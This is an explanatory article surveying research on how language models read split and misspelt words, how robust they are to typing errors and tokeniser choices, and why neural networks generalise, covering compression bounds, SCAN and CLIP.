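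Where a word is split can determine whether the model recognises it. After "ad|vanced", Llama predicts almost the same continuations as after the intact word, including "technology". After "advance|d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the beginning of "draft" or "diet". After "show|n", it predicts "ights", which would complete "nights". The most likely next token was the same as for the intact word in 78% of cases among the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, and in 24% among the lowest fifth.

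To find out what attention contributes, the researchers compared split words with the same last piece, such as "po|or", which the model reads well, and "err|or", which it reads badly. The MLP at "or" starts from the same embedding in both, so any difference must come from the first piece through attention. Copying the attention output at "or" from "po|or" into the run on "err|or" moved the representation towards "poor". In the second layer, this closed 53% of the gap between the failed and successful runs, more than any other single component did. The same swap between ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat" closed about 6% of the gap, compared with 51% for split words on the same measure, so the effect is largely specific to assembling words.

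Pairs with the same first piece, such as "fo|lder" and "fo|od", isolated the effect of the MLP because their attention outputs were nearly identical. Swapping the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while swapping the output of the layer 1 MLP closed 53%.

The signal from attention is weak. The three attention heads that mattered most wrote vectors with an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 to the whole word's embedding, so the MLP must do much of the assembly. When the researchers gradually increased the MLP's output from zero to normal strength, canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. They take this smooth rise as evidence that the MLP does not simply look the word up in a stored list. Canonicity was already 0.78 with the MLP's output at zero, so other components also contribute a good deal.

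In longer words, the middle pieces pass information along. Two-piece words reached 80% of the full effect by layer 2, and six-piece words reached it by layer 6, only four layers later.

Busigin and Pinter found both stages in all twelve models they tested, which ranged from GPT-2 to Google's Gemma 2. The number of layers needed depended on how a model encodes word order. For two-piece words, six models needed one to five layers. These use rotary encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between two tokens. Five other models, which learn a separate vector for each position in the text, needed five to ten. Busigin and Pinter suggest that these five must first identify which token comes immediately before another, but they did not test this.

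A probe on the early layers of Llama could predict whether the model would correctly assemble a split word. Given one successful and one failed split, the probe scored the successful one higher 94% of the time for isolated words and 97% for words in sentences. The researchers left out the middle 60% of cases, which made the task easier. A developer might still use such a probe to flag misread words before the model replies.

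This study tested only correctly spelt words that also had a single-token form. Rare names and technical terms have no such form to compare with, and a misspelling changes a word's letters as well as its tokens. The results therefore show how a model can combine "doc" and "tor" into "doctor", but they are only indirect evidence of how it reads "doctro".

### The inner lexicon

*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study that included misspelt words, proposed that a language model has an inner lexicon, a store of words it can recognise, including many that are not in its token vocabulary. The researchers first tested whether Llama 2-7B represents real words differently from strings such as a shuffled mixture of "direct", "ing" and other word pieces. A simple classifier told the two apart with 89% accuracy from the layer 13 representation of the last piece,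 but only 61% from the second-to-last piece. The result therefore seems to depend on the word being complete, because familiar combinations of pieces are not enough to explain it.

The researchers then split single-token words in ordinary text at random places and checked, layer by layer, which embedding in the vocabulary was closest to the representation of the last piece. In the best layer, the closest embedding was that of the original word for more than 80% of the words. Typing errors were considerably harder to undo than these splits. When the researchers swapped two neighbouring letters, deleted a letter or inserted one, the model recovered the correctly spelt word in about 40% of cases in the best layer, and in 66% of cases in at least one layer.

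Words that are always split into several tokens have no single embedding to compare with. Kaplan and colleagues tested these words by inserting the last token's representation into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. The model had never received such a vector as input, but it produced the right word in 64% of cases when the vector came from the best layers. For 22.6% of the words, it failed whichever layer the vector came from. Those words may be missing from the inner lexicon, or the model may represent them in a form that the test cannot detect.

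The two studies measured timing differently, so their results need not conflict. Kaplan and colleagues could read split words accurately only from about layer 8 onwards, but their method detects when the representation starts to look like the word's embedding, whereas patching shows when the necessary information has arrived. The studies also describe the MLPs differently. Kaplan and colleagues found that for 85% of words an MLP output promoted the whole word before the word became readable in the representation, which they interpret as retrieval from memory. Busigin and Pinter's smooth curve counts against retrieval of a single stored entry, but is easier to reconcile with the "soft" lexicon that Kaplan and colleagues have in mind, in which several vectors combine to form a word.

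### Neurons and heads that respond to typing errors

A neuron in a language model is one of the intermediate values that an MLP computes. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that are especially active when a word contains a typing error. They tested ten models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 32 billion weights. Each model received a definition, such as "a young swan", and had to name the word it defined, such as "cygnet". The researchers then inserted random characters into important words, as in "a youneg s5wan".

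An error usually increases the number of tokens, and some neurons might respond to that alone. Tsuji and colleagues therefore also split the correct words into as many pieces as the misspelt ones. They scored each neuron by

Δ = s(typing error) − max(s(correct), s(split)),

where s is the neuron's average activity on each version. They called the 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores typo neurons.

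All the models had many of these neurons in the middle layers. Gemma 2 also had many in the earliest layers, whereas Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 had many in the last ones. The researchers conclude that the early and late layers correct errors using nearby tokens and the middle layers use the wider context. They base this on other studies' findings about the layers and did not directly test what each group of neurons does.

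The table shows how switching off the typo neurons affects the Gemma 2 models' accuracy on definitions they originally answered correctly. The last two columns give their accuracy when one word of the definition is misspelt.

| Model | Correct text | Correct text, neurons off | Misspelt text | Misspelt text, neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
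| Gemma 2 27B | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons changed accuracy by at most 0.03, so the typo neurons do matter. But in every model, switching off the typo neurons reduced accuracy on correct text at least as much as on misspelt text. These neurons therefore seem to process words and grammar in general rather than form a separate spelling corrector.

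When the text contained an error, the attention heads whose behaviour changed most were attending more evenly across the text. This would help a model use the context to identify the word, but the evidence that it does is weak. In the two larger Gemma models, switching off these heads did less harm than switching off random ones. Tsuji and colleagues also acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish components that repair an error from those that the error disrupts.

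### Why scrambled words remain readable

A popular internet text claims that people can read words with scrambled letters as long as the first and last letters stay in place, an effect jokingly called typoglycemia. Some language models cope with such text even though they ignore the order of the inner letters, which makes "form" and "from" look the same. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) proposed that these models cope because few English words become identical this way, and the ones that do are used in very different contexts.

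The British National Corpus, a large collection of British texts and conversations, contains about 1.09 million distinct word forms. Only 1,372 of these, or roughly 0.12%, match another word when the order of the inner letters is ignored. Ignoring the order of all the letters, so that "listen" and "silent" also match, raises the share to only about 1.27%.

To test the second reason, the researchers hid such words in 2.55 million sentences and had BERT choose between the candidates. In "I am originally ... New York", the correct choice was "from" rather than "form". BERT chose correctly 96.6% of the time. Some of this success may come from pairs in which one word is much more common than the other. Accuracy was only 39% for "spectre" and "sceptre", which are both rare and occur in similar sentences. The rest of each sentence was also intact, whereas fully scrambling a text damages the context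 too. The experiment therefore shows that context is usually enough to identify the right candidate, but it doesn't show how a model gets from scrambled letters to the candidates.

Sperduti and Moreo also trained small BERT models on a version of Wikipedia in which the inner letters of each word were in alphabetical order, so that "people" became "pelope". On a standard set of language tasks, the model averaged 0.675, compared with 0.712 for one trained on normal text. Four times as much training raised its score to 0.709. A model trained on words with all their letters in alphabetical order scored 0.694 and did not improve with more training. Since the sorting always turns "people" into the same string, a model can learn "pelope" as a new word without unscrambling it.

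### How much accuracy typing errors cost

The internal evidence suggests that models repair many errors but not all, and tests of their answers support this. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 13 billion weights. Its program, MulTypo, imitates human typing errors in 12 languages. For instance, it replaces letters with their neighbours on the keyboard, and swaps two letters only if a typist would use different hands for them. It leaves numbers unchanged so that an error doesn't alter the correct answer to a maths problem.

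With one typing error per ten words, the largest Gemma model lost 3.7% of its average score and the smallest lost 9.9%. Size helped less consistently in the Qwen family, where the smallest and largest models both lost 5.7% and the middle one 8.2%. These figures are for models with instruction tuning, which trains a model further to follow requests. The tuning raised scores on clean text but did not make the models more robust to errors, and neither did adding more worked examples to the prompt.

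Losses were larger on tasks that require reasoning. The Qwen models were almost unaffected by one error per ten words when they judged whether one sentence follows from another. On primary-school maths problems, their accuracy fell from about 40% on clean text to about 27% with seven errors per ten words. A misread word probably does more harm in a maths problem because every later step depends on it. The effect also varied by language. With one error per ten words, Gemma's average score rose by 2% in English but fell by 11.9% in Russian, and Qwen's fell by 17.5% in Bengali.

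Voice assistants and customer service programs first have to recognise what kind of request they have received, such as setting an alarm. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) compared 41 open models with up to 9 billion weights on this task. Its robustness test used 500 requests to a voice assistant, with 60 possible intents. Among the 28 models that did reasonably well on clean text, swapping two neighbouring words lowered scores by 2.2 percentage points on average, and removing punctuation had almost no effect. Typing errors did by far the most damage, lowering scores by between 1.3 and 25.9 points.

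A model's accuracy on clean text did not predict how much accuracy it lost when the text contained errors. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest accuracy on clean text, 71.8%, but lost 11.7 points, whereas Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 62.4% and lost only 1.3 points. Ganesh and colleagues used one random set of errors, so the models might rank differently on another set. The model with the largest loss writes out its reasoning before it answers, but the test allowed only 20 tokens of output, so some of its failures may have come from running out of space.

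The newest models in these comparisons date from 2025, and none has more than 13 billion weights, so the results do not measure how often the much larger models behind today's chatbots misread typing errors. Sperduti and Moreo cite work from 2023 in which GPT-4 already coped well with heavily garbled text, so the larger models probably make fewer such errors than these small open models.

### The effect of the tokeniser

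To measure how much the tokeniser matters, Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models that differ only in their tokenisers. Comparing existing models can't show this, because they also differ in their training data and design. Each of the 14 has about one billion weights, not counting its embeddings, and was trained on 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish text. The researchers tested them on simple questions that most of the models could answer, such as naming the capital of France, and on altered versions written by native speakers. They measured the relative loss in accuracy, so a model that scores 80% on the original questions and 68% on the altered ones has a loss of 12/80 = 0.15.

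That was in fact the average loss for noise in English, such as typing and scanning errors. In the other languages it was 0.21. The best model had an average loss of 0.17 across all kinds of alteration, and the other thirteen had average losses of 0.22 to 0.27. The best model's tokeniser, TokenMonster, has only 32,000 tokens, and its developer built it from English text alone. The researchers suspect it did well because it limits the number of ways the same word can be split. Many tokenisers, for example, have different tokens for "hello" with and without a space before it. However, the model was less accurate than others on the unaltered questions.

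A tokeniser can also split text into the bytes in which computers store it, instead of into word pieces. ByT5's tokeniser does this. Each unaccented English letter is one byte, so "doctor" and "doctro" consist of the same six tokens with the last two swapped. The model with ByT5's tokeniser had the lowest loss for English spelling mistakes, 0.04, but its loss of 0.14 for English noise was close to the average. The same text also takes many more tokens when it is split into bytes. With the same number of training tokens, this model was trained on about 100 gigabytes of text, while the one with Gemma 2's tokeniser was trained on 471.

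Larger models did little better overall. Models with 300 million, one billion and seven billion weights and the same tokeniser had losses of 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22. Results were similar across sizes except on noise, which fits the advantage of larger models in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. The tokenisers differ in several ways, so the experiment shows that the choice of tokeniser matters but not exactly which property is responsible.

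### Noisy training data and predictable words

Models might cope with typing errors because their training text contains many of them. They might also work out the intended word from the context, as a reader can guess a word hidden by an ink blot. Spelling correctors have long combined the two kinds of information with Bayes' rule:

P(intended | typed, context) ∝ P(typed | intended) × P(intended | context).

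The first factor is the probability that somebody who means one word types another, which a model can learn from text with errors. The second is how well the intended word fits the context, which it can learn from clean text. The formula assumes that the error doesn't depend on the context.

Suppose somebody writes "I am originally form New York". The context might give "from" a probability of 0.9 and "form" a probability of 0.00001. Suppose also that people who mean "from" type "form" once in a thousand times, and people who mean "form" nearly always type it correctly. Multiplying each word's probability in context by the probability that someone who meant it would type "form" gives 0.0009 for "from" and about 0.00001 for "form". The probability that the writer meant "from" is then about 0.99. If the context favoured neither word, "form" would be about a thousand times more likely than "from".

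Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence that noisy training data plays a role. They compared MulTypo's errors with random errors and with changes from Wikipedia's edit history. The table shows how accurately a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion weights solved maths problems.

| Kind of error | 1 per 10 words | 4 per 10 words | 7 per 10 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.9% | 26.0% | 12.0% |
| From Wikipedia edits | 53.3% | 36.2% | 16.4% |
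| Human-like (MulTypo) | 53.8% | 42.7% | 38.8% |

Errors that resemble human ones did less harm than random errors. This may be because the model had seen similar errors in training, or because random errors make words harder to recognise. On some other tasks, the Wikipedia changes did more harm than random errors at the highest rate, possibly because some of them replace whole words.

The strongest evidence that models use context is BERT's success at choosing between words like "form" and "from" in intact sentences. Context seems to be less important when the pieces of a word identify it. Kaplan and colleagues recovered only slightly fewer words when they removed the preceding text. Sperduti and Moreo cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which language models relied more on a scrambled word's form than on its context. The two explanations are compatible, and their relative importance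 probably varies with the error. Training identical models on text with and without its natural misspellings would be a clearer test, but none of these studies did this.

### Under-trained tokens and invented transcripts

Models can also fail on input that contains no spelling mistake. Developers choose the vocabulary before they train the model, often using a different sample of text from the training data. A string that was common in that sample can therefore become a token that hardly ever occurs in the training data. Training then barely adjusts the token's embedding, which stays close to its random starting value. Researchers call such a token under-trained.

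The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that had its own token in the vocabulary of GPT-2 and GPT-3. In 2023, users found that some of OpenAI's models could not repeat the name and answered with an unrelated word such as "distribute". Context can help a model guess a misspelt word, but these requests gave no other clue to the name. In 2024, Sander Land and Max Bartolo published a method for finding such tokens automatically, so that developers can detect them before users do.

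Speech recognisers can fail when a recording contains no speech. OpenAI's Whisper, for example, writes a transcript one token at a time, using both the recording and the text it has already produced. A silent recording provides no evidence for one sentence over another, so by Bayes' rule the posterior is the same as the prior. If the system does not detect the silence, it produces text that is likely in general, which can be a fluent sentence that nobody spoke.

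Allison Koenecke and colleagues reported in 2024 that about 1% of the transcripts they examined from the 2023 version of Whisper contained whole phrases or sentences absent from the recording. This happened more often in recordings with long stretches without speech, which put people with the language disorder aphasia at a disadvantage because they tend to pause for longer. Developers can reduce the risk by using a separate program to detect speech and remove the silent stretches before transcription.

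## Why trained networks cope with inputs they have never seen

Almost every text people give a language model is new to it, because there are far more possible token sequences than any training data could contain. The model's response therefore depends on how it generalises, and generalisation covers several abilities.

A network generalises to new examples if it performs well on further inputs from the same source as its training data, such as more photographs from the same collection. It generalises to new combinations if it can handle familiar parts that never occurred together in training. Jang (2021), in *To Understand Language is to Understand Generalization*, gives the example of a model that has seen "Bob ate pizza" and "Alice ran home" and must then understand "Bob ran home". A network generalises to new kinds of input if it can handle out-of-distribution data, for instance by recognising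 pencil sketches after training only on photographs. The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Jang points out that for a robot that has learned to "stack many blocks" and "wash a dish", the instruction "wash many dishes" could count as a new combination or as more of a familiar task.

### Networks that can memorise random labels

Statisticians have long warned that a model flexible enough to fit any data will generalise badly because it will also fit the accidents of its training data, a problem they call overfitting. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that neural networks often avoid it. They took CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cats, frogs and trucks, and replaced all the training labels with random ones. A frog might now be labelled "truck", so learning the labels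 could not help a network classify new photographs.

| Training labels | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

Both rows describe the same type of network, with about 1.65 million weights. When trained on random labels, it memorised them perfectly but did no better than guessing on new images. It could have memorised the real labels in the same way, yet after training on them it classified almost 86% of new images correctly.

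Developers often discourage overfitting by penalising large weights or randomly cropping the training images. These measures raised accuracy on new images only to about 89%, so they do not explain most of the network's success. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, accuracy on new images fell steadily as the share of random labels grew. The networks learned the pattern in the remaining labels and memorised the random ones.

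The result was a problem for the usual theory, whose guarantees depend on how many different patterns a type of model could fit. One measure of this, Rademacher complexity, is how well the models can fit random labels. If the models can fit random labels perfectly, the theory guarantees nothing about new data. The researchers also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels for n inputs of d numbers each. For 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, that is 103,072 weights, far fewer than the network in the table had. The range of patterns a network could fit does not depend on which labels it is given, so that range cannot explain why real labels lead to generalisation and random ones do not.

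Even a network that memorises random labels learns something about the images. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that such training sometimes helped a network on a later task with different images. In other conditions it made performance worse, because the later layers had become too specialised.

### A preference for simple solutions

Many settings of a network's weights fit the same training data but produce different outputs on new inputs. The network's inductive bias determines which one training reaches. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that the random-label results are not puzzling once we distinguish what a model can fit from what it tends to fit. A designer can prevent overfitting by excluding complicated solutions, or by allowing every solution but preferring simple ones. Wilson calls this preference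 a soft inductive bias.

His main illustration is a polynomial with a penalty that grows with the power of x. Suppose the training data are the points (0, 0) and (1, 1). The line y = x and the curve y = x⁵ both pass through them, but at x = 2 they predict 2 and 32. If the penalty doubles with each power, it is 2 for the line and 2⁵ = 32 for the curve, so the learner picks the line over the curve. If more data arrive that lie on the curve, the learner switches to the curve, as long as fitting the data counts for more than the penalty. Such a learner can fit random points and still generalise when the data follow a simple pattern.

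In a neural network, a similar preference arises without anyone specifying it. Wilson suggests that simple solutions tolerate small changes to the weights and therefore take up more of the space of possible weight settings. He cites experiments in which researchers kept drawing random weights until a network fitted its training data. These networks generalised about as well as ones trained normally, which suggests that most settings that fit real data also generalise well. The preference for simple solutions seems stronger in larger networks, but Wilson considers the reason an open question.

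### The compression bound

One measure of a trained network's simplicity is the number of bits needed to describe it. Suppose that K bits are enough, that the n training examples are independent, and that the loss on each example lies between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

Test error here means the expected error on new examples from the same source. For a single model chosen before seeing the data, the probability that its test error exceeds its training error by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²). But training chooses a model after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to hold for all models at once. The proof therefore divides the permitted failure probability δ among them, giving a model with a K-bit description the share δ × 2⁻ᴷ. These shares add up to at most δ as long as no description is the beginning of another.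 Setting exp(−2nε²) equal to δ × 2⁻ᴷ and solving for ε gives the square root in the formula.

For K = 1 million bits, n = 100 million examples and δ = 0.01, the gap between test and training error is at most

√((693,147 + 4.6) / 200,000,000) ≈ 0.06.

A model with a training error of 5% would then have a test error of at most about 11%, with 99% probability. For K = 1 billion, the square root is about 1.86, so the bound gives no information, because an error can never exceed 1. The bound is informative only if the description takes fewer than about 2.9 bits per training example.

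Unlike Rademacher complexity, this bound distinguishes real labels from random ones. A random choice among ten labels contains log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. If a network has memorised 50,000 such labels, they can all be recovered from the network and the images, so the network's description must almost always take at least about 166,000 bits. The square root is then about 1.07. Because this exceeds 1, the bound permits any test error. Networks trained on real labels can have much shorter descriptions. Wilson cites a 2022 result which showed, with 95% probability, that the test error on CIFAR10 was at most 16.6% for a network with millions of weights.

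### Memorisation and compression in language models

Language models have much less room to memorise their training data than the networks in the random-label experiment, which had about 33 weights per image. John Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. Meta trained the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store 28.8 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits per token. Such a model can still memorise passages that occur often, but it has to predict most text from regularities in the data.

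*Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) describes a way to measure memorisation and generalisation separately, using an artificial language with 60 tokens and six-token strings. A model that has learned nothing needs 6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits to encode a string. The grammar allows only two million strings, so a model that has learned only the grammar needs log₂ 2,000,000 = 20.93 bits. If a trained model encodes a string from its training data in 12 bits, the saving of 8.93 bits must come from memorising that string. Nobody knows the exact grammar of English, so researchers cannot calculate this baseline for ordinary text.

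The compression bound is also harder to apply to language models, because the tokens of a text are not independent. One solution is to treat each document as a single example, but there are far fewer documents than tokens. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) obtained a bound of 12.12 bits per token for a heavily compressed model, compared with 15.62 bits for random guessing. For the original model the bound was 70.76 bits, far worse than guessing. The useful guarantee therefore applied only to the compressed model, which was much worse at predicting text, with an actual loss of 10.53 bits compared with 4.35 for the original.

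Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, derived a bound based on individual tokens for models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation. In a typical case with 3 bits per weight, the expected loss exceeds the training loss by at most 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits). The training loss is about 2 nats, and guessing at random among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8, so the bound is loose but informative. However, it applies only to predicting newly drawn next tokens in contexts from the training data, and does not cover the new contexts that users type.

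Shorter descriptions make such bounds tighter. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model by recording how it learned instead of listing its weights. The model, called the student, generates candidate training texts using a random number generator with a known starting value. A teacher model, which learns from real data, selects the candidates the student trains on. Anyone who has the student's starting weights and the list of selections can repeat the training and get the same student, so the list is a complete description. A selection takes many bits only where the teacher's and student's predictions differ.

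This method needs about 1 bit per weight to describe language models trained at the efficient ratio. Among models with the same loss, those with more weights had shorter descriptions. Qiu and colleagues therefore show that the number of weights is a poor measure of how complicated a trained model is. The bounds from this method are the best so far for models with billions of weights, and they become tighter as the models grow.

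### What the bound leaves unexplained

The compression bound guarantees that a model with a short description and a low training error will do well on new examples from the same source. It does not explain why such a model exists for photographs or English text, or why training finds it. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn argue in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) that explanations based on simplicity often hide this gap.

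They argue that an individual model is simple only relative to a language for describing it. Changing the encoding can make a short description long or a long one short. Counting parameters doesn't solve the problem, since the curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, but can separate arbitrarily large sets of suitably chosen points in every possible way. The compression bound holds for any encoding fixed in advance, but it is tight only if the models that fit the data happen to have short descriptions in that encoding. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) likewise explains that the bound is small when the learner's inductive bias suits the data.

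Wilson would reply that both neural networks and real-world data tend towards patterns with short descriptions, and he cites experimental evidence. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that this may be true but regard it as a substantive assumption about the world, not a general principle of good reasoning. They consider whether the way people collect and organise data makes simple patterns more common, but note that this explains little about internet text, which people write without any dataset in mind. They seem to be right on this point. The bound attributes networks' generalisation to how compressible real data are for them, but it doesn't explain why the data are so compressible.

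It also assumes that new examples come from the same source as the training data. It therefore gives no guarantee for "Bob ran home" if the training data systematically lack that combination, or for sketches if the training data contain only photographs.

### Coverage and recombination

There are two main accounts of how networks cope with unfamiliar inputs. According to the coverage account, the training data are so large and varied that most inputs are close to something in them. For example, a model that has seen thousands of questions about opening hours can answer one about an unfamiliar museum with little adaptation. According to the recombination account, the network learns parts that it can combine in new ways, such as representations of words and of their grammatical roles.

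The difference matters because a thousand subjects, a thousand verbs and a thousand objects can be combined into a billion sentences. If a network only adapts similar examples, its training data must be spread across that whole range. If it can recombine parts, a few thousand sentences might be enough to teach it each word. The coverage account predicts that accuracy will fall with distance from the training examples, whereas the recombination account predicts that a new combination of well-known parts will cause little difficulty.

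### The dispute between Marcus and Elman

In 1998 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that the neural networks of the time could not generalise outside their training space. One of his examples was a task that people find easy. The learner sees only even binary numbers, which end in 0, such as 00110, and then has to copy odd ones, such as 00111.

Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, repeated the task with five-digit binary numbers. A standard network copied all the even numbers but only 12% of the odd ones. The last input was always 0 during training, and the usual learning method does not change the weights attached to an inactive input, so those weights kept their random starting values. A convolutional network copied 100% of the odd numbers. It uses the same weights at every position, so what it had learned about copying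 a 1 elsewhere also applied to the last position.

Marcus was therefore right about the standard network but not about neural networks in general. Mitchell and Bowers add that people succeed because they notice that every position works the same way. If each position had its own arbitrary symbols and the output reordered them, people would struggle with an unseen symbol too. A transformer also applies the same attention and MLP weights at every position, so it avoids the standard network's failure. But each token still has its own embedding, so an under-trained token such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" causes trouble for much the same reason as Marcus's last digit.

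Elman (1998), in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*, replied to Marcus by distinguishing a network's ability to handle a kind of feature it has never encountered from its ability to use a familiar word in a new role. He thought the second was more important. Failure at the first did not trouble him, because animals fail too. Cats raised without seeing horizontal stripes, for example, do not develop the neurons that respond to them.

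In one experiment, a small recurrent network learned to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language with 1,030 possible sentences. The training set contained 1,000 sentences, in which "boy" was often a subject but never an object. After 5,000 training steps, the network still gave "boy" little weight as a continuation of "the girl talks to". After 10,000 steps, it predicted "boy" as an acceptable object. The word had occurred in many of the same contexts as "girl", "Sue" and "Bob", so the network represented it similarly and used it in the same way.

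After much more training on the same sentences, the network stopped predicting "boy" as an object. Elman considers this reasonable, because a gap that persists in a large sample may reflect a rule. English speakers say "the ice disappeared" but not "she disappeared the ice", and learners have to infer that the second is wrong from never hearing it. He also trained 22 networks for the same length of time on collections of 20 to 5,000 sentences. Those with more sentences learned the grammar better. They did better even on six words that occurred equally often in every collection, because they had learned about similar words from the additional sentences.

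The simulation supports recombination, but it also shows that recombination depends on what the training data covers. The network could use "boy" in a new position only because other evidence in the data showed that "boy" behaves like "girl".

### Invented words

A newly invented word cannot have occurred in the training data, but a model's sensible use of it may still depend on similar material that did. When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, its researchers told the model that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it and asked for an example sentence. The model's sentence used "screeghed", a plausible past tense. The coverage account can also explain this, since the training data contain many definitions followed by examples, and "screeg" consists of familiar word pieces.

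Valentin Hofmann and colleagues designed a more revealing test in 2025. English turns some adjectives into nouns with "-ness", as in "selfishness", and others with "-ity", as in "availability". The researchers gave the language model GPT-J invented adjectives such as "friquish" and "cormasive" and recorded which ending it favoured. They compared the results with those of two simpler programs that had learned from the words in GPT-J's training data, one by deriving general rules and the other by storing words and comparing each new word with similar ones.

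For adjectives like "friquish", where almost all similar words take the same ending, both programs predicted GPT-J's choices equally well. For types of adjective that take either ending, the program that compared words was much more accurate. GPT-J's choices also depended on how often individual words occurred in its training data, even for the regular types, which a general rule would not predict. In this part of English, the model seems to generalise from similar examples, which fits the coverage account. The finding covers one model and one choice between endings, and doesn't establish how models handle sentence structure or the meaning of new words.

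### The SCAN commands

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published SCAN, the best-known test of new combinations, in 2018. It is a set of about 20,000 simple commands, each paired with the actions that carry it out. For example, "walk twice and turn left" becomes WALK WALK LTURN. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks on some of the commands and tested them on others. The table shows approximate results for their best networks.

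| Commands in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random selection | 100% |
| New combinations with "turn left" | 90% |
| Commands with longer action sequences than in training | 21% |
| New combinations with "jump" | 1% |

In the "jump" test, the training data contained "jump" by itself and many phrases built from other verbs, such as "walk twice". A person who knows these can easily understand "jump twice". The networks failed because "jump" had appeared in only one context, which gave them little evidence that it works like "walk". They did far better with "turn left", whose action, LTURN, had occurred within many other sequences.

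Later work showed that the failure depended heavily on the training data. In 2022 Arkil Patel and colleagues changed that data, for instance by including many more verbs, and standard networks reached near-perfect accuracy on tests like the one with "jump". A network can learn a few verbs separately, but when there are many it does better to learn what "twice" does to any verb.

In 2023 Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on many small invented languages. Words meant different things in each language, and the network had to work out new combinations from a few examples. People scored about 81% on a similar task, and the transformer matched them closely, including some of their mistakes. It also solved SCAN's "jump" test with more than 99% accuracy, but it failed completely on longer action sequences. Training had taught it to recombine words only within familiar limits.

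Large language models can succeed even on SCAN's longer commands with suitable prompts. Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google reported in 2022 that one of OpenAI's models solved at least 99% of them when the prompt contained 14 examples and showed how to break a command into simpler ones. With a standard prompt for step-by-step reasoning, it solved 16%. The better prompt supplied the method of decomposition, so the model didn't have to find it. SCAN had also been public for years, so the model may have seen it during training.

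The same network can also succeed more often at one action than at another. *How Neural Networks Generalize*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes experiments by Felix Hill and colleagues with simulated agents that learned to carry out instructions. When an instruction involved an object that the agents had not encountered in training for that action, they lifted the right object more than 91% of the time but put it in the right place only about half the time.

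### Scale and composition

Several studies from 2025 examined whether larger networks and more data solve the problem. Florian Redhardt, Yassir Akram and Simon Schug found that scaling up both let standard networks handle new combinations in artificial tasks, provided the training examples covered the range of tasks well enough. In the networks that succeeded, a linear probe could recover the separate components of a task from the representations.

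Arnas Uselis, Andrea Dittadi and Seong Joon Oh reached a similar conclusion for images. In their experiments, the number of different combinations of properties in the training data mattered more than the number of images. Varied combinations led the networks to represent an object as a sum of its properties. Suppose a network represents red as (1, 0), blue as (−1, 0), a car as (0, 1) and a cup as (0, −1), and adds the colour to the shape. After seeing a red car, a blue car and a blue cup, it can represent a red cup, which it has never seen, as (1, −1). If the training data had contained only red cars and blue cups, the network could not have learned which differences were due to colour and which to shape.

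Hoyeon Chang and colleagues trained transformers on an artificial two-step task, in which the result of looking up one pair of symbols was needed to look up another. The networks generalised only by swapping fragments that the training data had shown to be equivalent in the same contexts. The amount of data they needed grew at least as fast as the square of the number of symbols. Using networks with 20 times as many weights did not reduce this amount, but training on the intermediate steps did.

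Neither account is sufficient by itself. Networks can learn parts that they recombine, which a pure coverage account would not predict, but they learn these parts only from data that show each one in enough different combinations. The experiments used artificial tasks and mostly small networks, so they do not measure how often the largest current language models fail on new combinations.

### Data diversity in image models

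Image models provide a second test, because researchers can search the training images for ones that resemble the test images. OpenAI's CLIP, published in 2021, learned from 400 million captioned images. It has two networks, one for images and one for text, trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the photograph's vector with the vectors of phrases such as "a photo of a dog".

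OpenAI compared CLIP with a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. The two were equally accurate on ImageNet's test images, but their accuracy differed on other kinds of picture.

| Test images | Network trained on ImageNet | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| Objects in unusual positions and surroundings | 32.6% | 72.3% |
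| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
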